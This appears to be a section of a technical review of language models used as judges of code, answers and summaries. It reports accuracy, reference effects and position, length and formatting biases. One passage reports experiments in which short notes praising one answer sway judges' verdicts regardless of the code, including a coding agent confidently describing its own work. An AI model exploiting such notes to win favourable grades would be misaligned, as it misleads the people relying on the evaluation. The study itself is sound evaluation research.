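The procedure seems to matter less with a stronger judge. On HumanEval-X without references, CodeJudge was 8 points more accurate than asking the plain question with GPT-3.5, but only 4 points with Llama 3 70B (81.7% against 77.4%).

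Tong and Zhang also examined 600 of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts. In 53% the judge misread the program's logic, and in 26% it misread the task. In the other 21% it failed code for lacking error handling that the task didn't need. For example, it might fail `average_cars` for crashing on an empty list even if the task guaranteed at least one day of counts.

### Judging Java and Python functions

Crupi and colleagues tested eight judges on 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions from the CoderEval problems that survived their checks. The same eight models had written most of the functions, and the rest were the benchmark's human-written solutions. Each judge saw the task description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code. GPT-4-turbo did best overall, with these results:

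| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions it accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions it accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Kappa with the test results | 0.21 | 0.10 |

If 50 of 100 Java functions were correct, GPT-4-turbo would accept 36 correct ones and 25 wrong ones, so 41% of the functions it approved would be faulty. The smallest judges, such as DeepSeek Coder 1.3B and CodeLlama 7B, had kappas close to zero. CodeJudge's analysis prompt didn't help GPT-4-turbo much, with kappas of 0.15 for Java and 0.11 for Python.

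In a sample of wrong functions that the judges accepted, the judge missed a bug in 37% of cases, lacked information about other code the function needed to use in 32%, and had an ambiguous task description in 27%. When judges rejected correct functions, the most common reason (33%) was an invented problem, such as criticism of a statement that wasn't in the code. Missing context can't be the main cause of the errors, though, because the results were similar for functions that don't depend on outside code.

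Crupi and colleagues also conclude that the judges underrate human-written code. They subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted. For GPT-4-turbo on Java, the difference was −0.47 for human-written functions and between +0.19 and +0.41 for model-written ones. But they had already removed every human-written solution that failed its tests. A judge can't overrate a set of functions that are all correct, so part of this contrast comes from the selection. GPT-4-turbo still rejected 47% of the human-written functions, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions. Some of that gap may be because the human-written set includes solutions to problems that the models couldn't solve.

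Another experiment tested whether the judges understood the code when their verdicts were correct. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. For each function, they made one copy with a small bug and another that looked different but did the same thing, for example with a renamed variable. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java copies and 36% of the harmless Python ones, so it would probably have rejected some of the buggy copies even without the bug. The inserted bugs also seem easier to spot than the ones models make themselves, since GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the wrong Java functions.

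### Reasoning models on harder problems

GPT-4-turbo is now an old model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 newer judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competition problems. One answer in each pair is correct, and the judge has to find it. The pairs cover three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs.
- In code repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two fixes.
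- In unit-test writing, it sees the problem and two tests, each an input with an expected output, and chooses the test whose output is right.

The general-purpose judges had to write their own solution before comparing the answers. This gave them a reference, though it could be wrong. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the average accuracy for seven of the judges, and guessing would give 50%.

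| Judge | Reasoning model | Generation | Repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% |
| Prometheus 14B | No | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% |

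Reasoning models did much better, in line with the earlier finding that reasoning helps most on mathematics and code. Even the small Qwen3-8B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programs and repairs. Training a model as a judge didn't make up for a lack of reasoning, and it could even hurt. RM-R1-32B, which was trained for judging, averaged 62.6% over the three tasks, while the reasoning model it was built from averaged 67.7%. Unit tests were usually the hardest task, probably because the judge has no code to inspect and must work out the correct outputs itself.

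The order of the answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B tended to prefer the second answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. (A later section covers position bias in general.)

Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each program by itself from 1 to 5, but about half the pairs tied. With Qwen3-14B, 45.5% of pairs were ranked correctly, 7.6% were ranked incorrectly and 46.9% tied. Counting each tie as half right gives 69%, compared with 72% for pairwise choices. The gap was wider for Qwen3-32B (64% against 75%). Weighting the scores by probability might have broken some of these ties, but the researchers didn't test this.

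Judges were slightly more accurate when they saw the model's full answer, including its explanation, than when they saw only the code. Average accuracy across the 12 judges was 71.4% with the full answer, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the code alone, comments removed.

Choosing the best of several programs is harder than choosing between two. Jiang and colleagues had models write five programs for each problem and counted a judge as right only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 81.9% of cases when judging programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 42.5% when judging its own. Every other judge also did worse on Gemini's programs, so Gemini's mistakes must be harder to spot. As models write better code, the remaining bugs may become harder for judges to find, so accuracy on older programs is a poor guide to accuracy on new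 ones.

### Notes that change the verdict

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the same pairs to test whether judges respond to claims about the code instead of the code itself. The researchers left both answers unchanged and added short notes to the prompt, such as "A refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" for the first answer and "The original, unrefined draft" for the second. The table shows accuracy on code generation when the correct program came first and when it came second. The researchers tested the GPT judge with these notes only when the correct program came first.

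| Note about the first program | Qwen3-4B, correct first / second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first / second | GPT, correct first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% / 75.4% | 61.0% / 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% / 65.5% | 86.9% / 16.8% | 89.2% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% / 66.9% | 92.6% / 8.4% | 88.9% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% / 71.7% | 78.1% / 23.9% | 84.2% |
| Long and detailed | 57.6% / 80.2% | 30.4% / 72.1% | 70.0% |

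With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program 93% of the time when that program was correct and 92% of the time when it was wrong, so its verdict depended very little on the code. Qwen3-4B still used the code, but the notes changed how often it chose the first program. GPT's higher accuracy with some notes doesn't show better judgement, because those notes always praised the correct program.

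Averaging the two orders, the usual remedy for position bias, also hides the effect of the "refined" note for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy is 71.5% without the note and 71.1% with it. This works only because the note always describes whichever program comes first. In practice, such a claim describes one particular program, as when a coding agent confidently describes its own work, and stays with that program when the order changes, so averaging would not hide its effect.

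Notes can also have opposite effects on different tasks. When a note attributed the first answer to the well-known model AlphaCode2, GPT's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 86.3% on repairs but fell from 77.5% to 62.5% on unit tests, although the first answer was correct in both cases. Developers can't correct for such notes with a fixed adjustment, so it is safer to remove claims about the code's author or quality before passing the code to the judge.

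Zhao and colleagues also ran each comparison twice without notes, at a temperature of 0.6. GPT repeated its choice in 85% of code-generation pairs, 93% of repair pairs and 70% of unit-test pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its choice in 59% of code-generation pairs, but this rose to 86% with the note about a confident tone, because the model then nearly always chose the first program.

Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict for only 44% of pairs. It often failed because it wrote until it ran out of space or started solving the problem instead. The accuracy figures exclude these failures.

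### Bash commands

Commands in Bash, a language that administrators use to control servers, are hard to test automatically because their effect depends on the state of the machine. Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, therefore developed two ways to judge them without references. In functionality matching, a model lists what the task requires, separately describes what the script does, and compares the two in both directions. In the other method, the model translates the script into pseudocode, a plain outline of the steps, and compares that with the requirements.

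They tested both methods on scripts that IBM's Granite 34B had written for 150 tasks, using the results of running the scripts as labels. Both methods usually matched these labels better than ICE-Score did, by up to 8%, and combining the two methods often helped slightly.

Each method relies on a model's description of the task or the script, which can introduce errors. One example task is to find the group that owns the most files in a server's `/home` folder. The model's list of requirements starts with checking that the folder exists, which the user never asked for. The example script does check, but a correct one-line command without the check could be marked wrong. Pseudocode can omit a small detail that makes the real command wrong, so an incorrect script could pass.

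Vo and colleagues also sent the judge's comments back to the model that wrote the script. On 50 system administration tasks, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of working scripts from 52% to 76%, while asking the model to review its own work raised it to 64%. On 50 general tasks, the judge's comments helped slightly less than self-review (72% against 74%), a difference of one script. The researchers ran the revised scripts to check whether they worked, so these gains can't just reflect higher scores from the judge.

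### Summaries of code

Tests can't check the short comments developers write to summarise what a function does, so researchers use human ratings instead. Crupi and colleagues collected 1,163 summaries of 198 Java and Python functions, written by the original developers and five models. Nine people with degrees in computing rated the summaries from 1 to 5, with three people rating each one. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among the raters and for agreement between GPT-4-turbo and the raters' median score.

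| Quality | Among raters, Java / Python | GPT-4-turbo and raters, Java / Python |
|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy (covers what the code does) | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo was clearly more useful for scoring code summaries than for deciding whether code was correct. The three CodeLlama judges' scores hardly agreed with the raters' scores, and the 7-billion-parameter version gave almost every Java summary a 4 for content. Giving GPT-4-turbo the raters' detailed guidelines lowered its agreement with their scores on all three qualities in both languages.

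The ratings also show why the developers' comments make poor references. For Java, the raters gave the comments an average of 2.97 for content, compared with 4.68 for GPT-4-turbo's summaries.

### When to run the code

If a task has good tests and the code is safe to run, test results should decide whether the code is correct. A judge's approval is weak evidence against a failed test, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong program in 18% of pairs. When full tests take too many resources and the judge is unreliable, Zhao and colleagues suggest simpler checks, such as compiling the program or running a few light tests. Vo and colleagues used both a syntax checker and a judge on every Bash script.

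A judge can still find bugs that the tests miss. `average_cars` would pass a test suite with no empty-list case, but a judge that reads the task could point out that the function crashes on an empty list. A developer can easily check this by running the function. Checking a claim that an output is wrong is harder because someone also has to know the right output, and the unit-test results show that judges often get this wrong.

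A test suite can't replace the judge for assessing readability and fit with a codebase. CoNaLa's usefulness ratings and the ratings of code summaries cover only part of these qualities, and a judge given a single function can't detect whether it duplicates code elsewhere in the project.

The same limit affects whole patches, which may change several files at once. Coding agents already use judges to rank patches, but the accuracy figures above come from single functions, competition problems and short scripts. A patch can break code that the judge never sees, and missing context was already behind about a third of the wrong approvals that Crupi and colleagues examined. Running the project's existing tests can catch some of this damage, while the judge checks whether the patch does what the user asked. (A later section covers RuVerBench, which tests rubric verdicts on agentic coding.)

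## Question answering: experiments that change what the judge is shown

Unlike code, most answers to questions can't be run against tests. To grade one without a reference, a judge typically reads the question, the answer and a description of each score. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), for example, used a five-point scale for truthfulness, where 1 is a clear falsehood, 3 is a mix of correct and incorrect content, and 5 is a fully truthful answer that doesn't mislead. The prompt also told the judges to ignore style, length and tone.

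A judge can assess whether an answer is clear and well organised by reading it, but checking whether it is correct often takes knowledge or calculation. In an example from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. An answer that gives $3,000, the amount she paid in 2023, could be just as fluent. To reject it, the judge has to apply the accounting rule and do the sum, which more or less means answering the question itself.

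### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this matters. A team of finance professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations, each question with a worked answer. Every question took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which come with reference answers by GPT-4. Fifteen of those 40 answers were wrong or used invalid reasoning, so the researchers rewrote them.

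Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The finance professionals marked all the BFF-Bench responses. The resulting dataset is called VERDICTS. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear decision.

All the models except Gemma then served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. It had either no reference, its own answer as a reference, or the human-written answer as a reference. The judges had also answered the questions earlier, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, as reported in the April 2026 revision of the paper. In each cell, the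 first figure is for questions the judge had answered correctly and the second is for questions it had not.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
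| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

If we ignore ties, a kappa of 0.78 means GPT-4o picked the correct response in about 89% of pairs, and 0.30 means about 65%. Writing its own reference answer first helped every judge on the questions it could answer. On questions the judge could not answer, this lowered kappa for four of the five judges, because they were comparing the responses with a wrong answer.

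Judges agreed less with people when marking single responses as correct or incorrect, but the pattern was similar. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa with people was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human reference. Over all the questions, the small Qwen2.5 7B agreed with people more when it had human references (0.63) than GPT-4o did without them (0.47).

The low agreement seems to come mainly from the judges not knowing the answer. The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder in general, but a human reference restored most of the agreement on those same questions. The comparison favours the human references a little, because the people who marked the responses saw the same references and had instructions to treat them as correct, so they and the judge were grading against the same answers. This is unlikely to explain a rise in agreement from 0.30 to 0.83, since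 the finance professionals had checked the references carefully.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a reference helps because a person wrote it or because it is correct. They gave all five judges different kinds of reference for the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Human-written answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 |
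| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written answer with an error added | 0.21 |

The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.08, so the gap between the top two rows could be noise. Having people check a model's answers may therefore work nearly as well as having them write their own. The wrong references did far more harm than the irrelevant ones, because they led judges to reject correct responses. Wrong references do occur in practice, as in the faulty answers supplied with MT-Bench. Giving a judge its own answers as references also made it more lenient towards its own responses, a bias covered in the next section.

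An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), had already noticed that judges given a reference could grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

### Accepting plausible wrong answers

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference answer tended to accept wrong answers in experiments covering three languages. Adding a reference to the prompt reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, though this is the largest effect they found and doesn't show how large the typical one is. Where they had human labels, the changes generally agreed with them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* suggests that judges are generous because most responses look good when seen alone.

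Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* includes a similar check, in which its judges rated answers already known to be right or wrong, both with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

Newer models have these problems too. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen3 models as judges of answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many of the questions ask for a figure that summarises the research literature, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B, each with a different way of finding information, wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

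Each judge graded these answers with the answer key, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither. The table shows kappa, with the share of wrong answers the judge accepted in brackets.

| Judge | Answer key | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 (0.1%) | 0.576 (8.9%) | 0.557 (11.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 (10.3%) | 0.226 (30.1%) | 0.087 (45.7%) |
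| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 (17.0%) | 0.248 (25.6%) | 0.112 (58.0%) |

Claude's near-perfect result with the key is expected because the same key produced the labels. The small gain from retrieved material is more informative. The judge got at most eight passages, too few to confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers, so the information limit described earlier applies here too.

Without the key, both Qwen judges gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although it was the worst of the six, with 4.2% of its answers correct. With the retrieved material, Claude rejected a third of the correct answers, but it also accepted wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 204 would be correct. Claude would reject 68 of these and accept 71 wrong answers, so it would report an accuracy of about 21%, close to the true 20.4%, even though nearly 140 of its verdicts would be wrong.

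One of the six systems could query the database directly, and its wrong answers were especially hard to spot. Claude accepted 46.6% of them when it saw only the question and answer. When it also saw the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%, because it could notice mistakes such as computing a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

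References can also help on tasks with no single correct answer, but the prompt has to explain how to use them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, choose the better of two responses on five human-labelled datasets, most of them about following instructions. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of these judges, wrote most of the references.

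| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | None | 72.3% |
| More detailed comparison | None | 73.7% |
| Basic comparison with a reference | Judge's own | 73.3% |
| Basic comparison with a reference | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

The researchers' own prompt, RefEval, instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it, and penalize unnecessary additions. With GPT-4o's references, these instructions raised accuracy by 5.1 points over the basic prompt. Without them, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added only 0.7 points.

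RefEval also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Judges that share a wrong reference would also agree more, so the higher accuracy is better evidence that the verdicts improved. Weak judges gained most. Llama 3 8B went from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B went only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Part of the gain may therefore come from passing a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one. References edited by people also helped frontier judges, but Shi and colleagues tested this on only one dataset.

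### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge might not follow the reference answer it is given. Suppose repairs to the harbour bridge were expected to take six months but took eight, and a user asks how long the bridge was closed. The reference answer is eight months, but if the judge learned the six-month estimate from the original news story, it may reject the correct answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately created such conflicts. They replaced the correct reference for a question with a wrong one, and wrote one answer that matched the correct reference and another that matched the wrong one. The judge's task was to accept an answer only if it matched the reference in the prompt. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random replacement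 was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the replacement. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
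| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges failed most often by rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. Their own knowledge seems to be the cause, because the drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge believed. Drops were also smaller for facts that change quickly, which judges probably hold weaker beliefs about.

Among models without built-in reasoning, larger ones are no more reliable in this respect. Lee and colleagues conclude the same about larger models in general, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and reasoning also helped Qwen3-30B a great deal. Telling GPT-4o, an older model without built-in reasoning, to explain its reasoning first increased its drop on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A prompt that told it more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop to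 34.1 points.

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judges followed the wrong references too readily. The difference probably depends on how strongly the judge disagrees with the reference. A small error in a difficult finance answer is easier to miss than an absurd answer to a familiar science question. In a few cases, Krumdick and colleagues' judges noticed the error and overruled the reference. Overruling helps when the reference is wrong but does harm when the judge's knowledge is out of date, so it is safer to have judges report such conflicts than resolve them silently.

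### Incomplete references and retrieved facts

A reference can be correct and still leave out other correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied short answers to general-knowledge questions from EVOUNA, a dataset that marks answers by whether they agree with a list of references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong are factually correct. Judges that saw only the references also rejected correct answers. Of 624 development answers, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

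Feng and colleagues' method, FactForm, looks up facts when the references don't settle the matter. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so that the answer can't influence which evidence it finds. It then condenses the results into a short note. The judge reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form that a program converts into a score B:

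- An answer that matches a reference gets 1.
- If it differs from the references, it gets 1 when the note supports it and 0 when the note contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the question, the judge relies on its own knowledge, and the answer gets 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" or 0 for "incorrect".
- A false statement about the very thing the question asks multiplies the score by 0.25.

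Other rules cover vague and partial answers. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

Suppose someone asks who designed the harbour bridge. The references name only the engineer, and the answer names the architect who worked with him. If the note confirms the architect's role and h is 0.9, the score is 0.99. If the note doesn't mention the role but the judge believes the answer is correct, the score is 0.765.

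Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers and had people check the facts in 400 of them. They averaged two errors, the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean shortfall from 1 on correct ones. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, this balanced error was 0.077 for FactForm and 0.112 for the best of eight reference-based graders, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts. FactForm had a much smaller shortfall on correct answers (0.082 against 0.198) but scored wrong ones somewhat higher (0.073 against 0.027).

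Retrieved facts explain only part of the improvement. Without the note, the form still reached 0.087, because it let the judge use its own knowledge when an answer differed from the references. Complete references are hard to improve on: on the answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the yes-or-no judge had the lower balanced error (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer as a reference-based judge, and with GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, its balanced error was no lower than that of the reference-based judges.

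### A reference in place of the source, or beside it

When an answer depends on a source, a judge can be shown the source, a reference or both. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested these combinations on public datasets. They recorded their predictions in a private repository before running the experiments, and derived many of them from a theory of control systems. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the threshold set in advance. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

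Showing the judge the source document improved accuracy more than changing the judge did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Guessing would give 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but was hardly better without the document.

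A reference was a poor replacement for the source when the task allowed many good outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged sentences it judged factually wrong in FRANK, a set of news summaries with human labels for such errors. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
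| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Human-written reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Showing the judge the article raised precision by 0.195. Adding the reference then lowered it by 0.160, which removed 82% of the gain. In the bridge story, the editor's summary leaves out the ferry, so a judge that relies on the summary will flag the true sentence about the ferry as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this explanation.

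The result comes from one dataset and one judge, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures. It also seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that references help on open-ended tasks. Their judges chose between two responses, so a detail missing from the reference could count against both. A judge that checks sentences one at a time can wrongly mark a sentence as an error when the reference lacks a detail it contains. The instructions in RefEval may also have made a difference.

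References worked much better on questions with a single correct answer. Kumar and colleagues used 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval, a dataset of errors made by language models. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the source text containing the relevant facts, and 0.645 with neither. Adding the reference to the source text raised accuracy by 0.051. This test was exploratory, and part of the reference's advantage arises because the correct answers repeat it. The reference's lead was smaller (88.2% against 85.0%) on a fairer measure, the share of invented answers the judge caught.

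Even the question can mislead a judge without a source. In another HaluEval test, the judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and treat it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

The remaining tests changed the source itself. They used RAGTruth, a set of answers that were based on retrieved passages and had their errors marked by people. Showing the judge a document from another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while showing it the correct source lowered them to 7.5. Hiding the correct source among up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

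Kumar and colleagues also shortened the source to the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The share of errors the judge found fell from 92.7% to 90.8%, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered the share of errors found by only half a point. A small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, so these RAGTruth figures are less certain than those based directly on human labels.

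## Experiments on bias and inconsistency

Some experiments withhold the source or the reference, which a judge needs. Others change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of two responses, and measure how the verdict changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe several of these tests for chat assistants, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench and used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 as judges.

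### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which produced pairs of similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of pairs and Claude v1 in 24%.

Newer judges still change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes, especially when the answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows how often swapping the order of a pair changed the verdict.

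| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include ordinary differences of opinion.

A changed verdict doesn't prove that the order caused it, because an unsure judge may answer differently each time. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate the two explanations with a simple calculation. Suppose a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p, regardless of order. Its two verdicts then name different winners with probability

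$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q. The winner changes whenever the judge picks the same position twice, which has probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 \ge 0.5$$

A judge whose verdicts conflict in more than half of pairs must be responding to position. Gemma 2's verdicts conflicted in 78.8% of pairs, the rate we would expect if it picked the first response 88% of the time. The rates for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were 47.3% and 42.1%, which chance alone could explain. All these judges are older open models.

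Comparing two identical responses is too easy a test for position bias. The judges of 2023 called identical answers a tie every time, yet they strongly favoured the first of two similar answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses this test to conclude that position bias is now negligible, because its five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, hardly ever favoured the first copy. The judges were less stable on real MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik counted conflicting verdicts as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%.

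The usual remedy is also to count conflicts as ties, so that a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it leaves the judge without a verdict on the pairs that are hardest for it. Counting conflicts as ties raised the five judges' agreement with MT-Bench's human labels by 1 to 5 percentage points, but lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse response has superficial appeal. About a quarter of the MT-Bench labels are ties, so an extra tie often matches the label. Every LLMBar pair has a better response, so a tie always counts as wrong.

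### Length and formatting

To test whether models prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the new list before the old one. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Soumik ran a similar test with 50 pairs in which one response was a longer version of the other but added no new facts (an average of 178 words against 64). In another 50 pairs, the two responses had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or Markdown version minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

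| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With only 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no length preference. Both judges do prefer longer answers when the extra text adds content. Given a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, each chose the complete one in at least 96% of 25 pairs. The other three judges also did well on this test, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would too.

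Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. The judges' preference was strongest on mathematics and factual questions, where lists and headings are useful, and weakest on creative writing. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the Markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Since a strong preference remains, Soumik recommends converting all responses to the same format before judging. None of his prompts reliably reduced the preference for length. Some benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval, adjust the results for length afterwards, which can also remove credit for useful detail.

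A judge can agree with people more often without these biases shrinking. Soumik combined a rubric, step-by-step analysis and judging each pair in both orders, which raised Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench labels from 58.0% to 69.5%. The same change raised its Markdown score to 0.73 and moved its length score from −0.12 to +0.14.

### Self-preference

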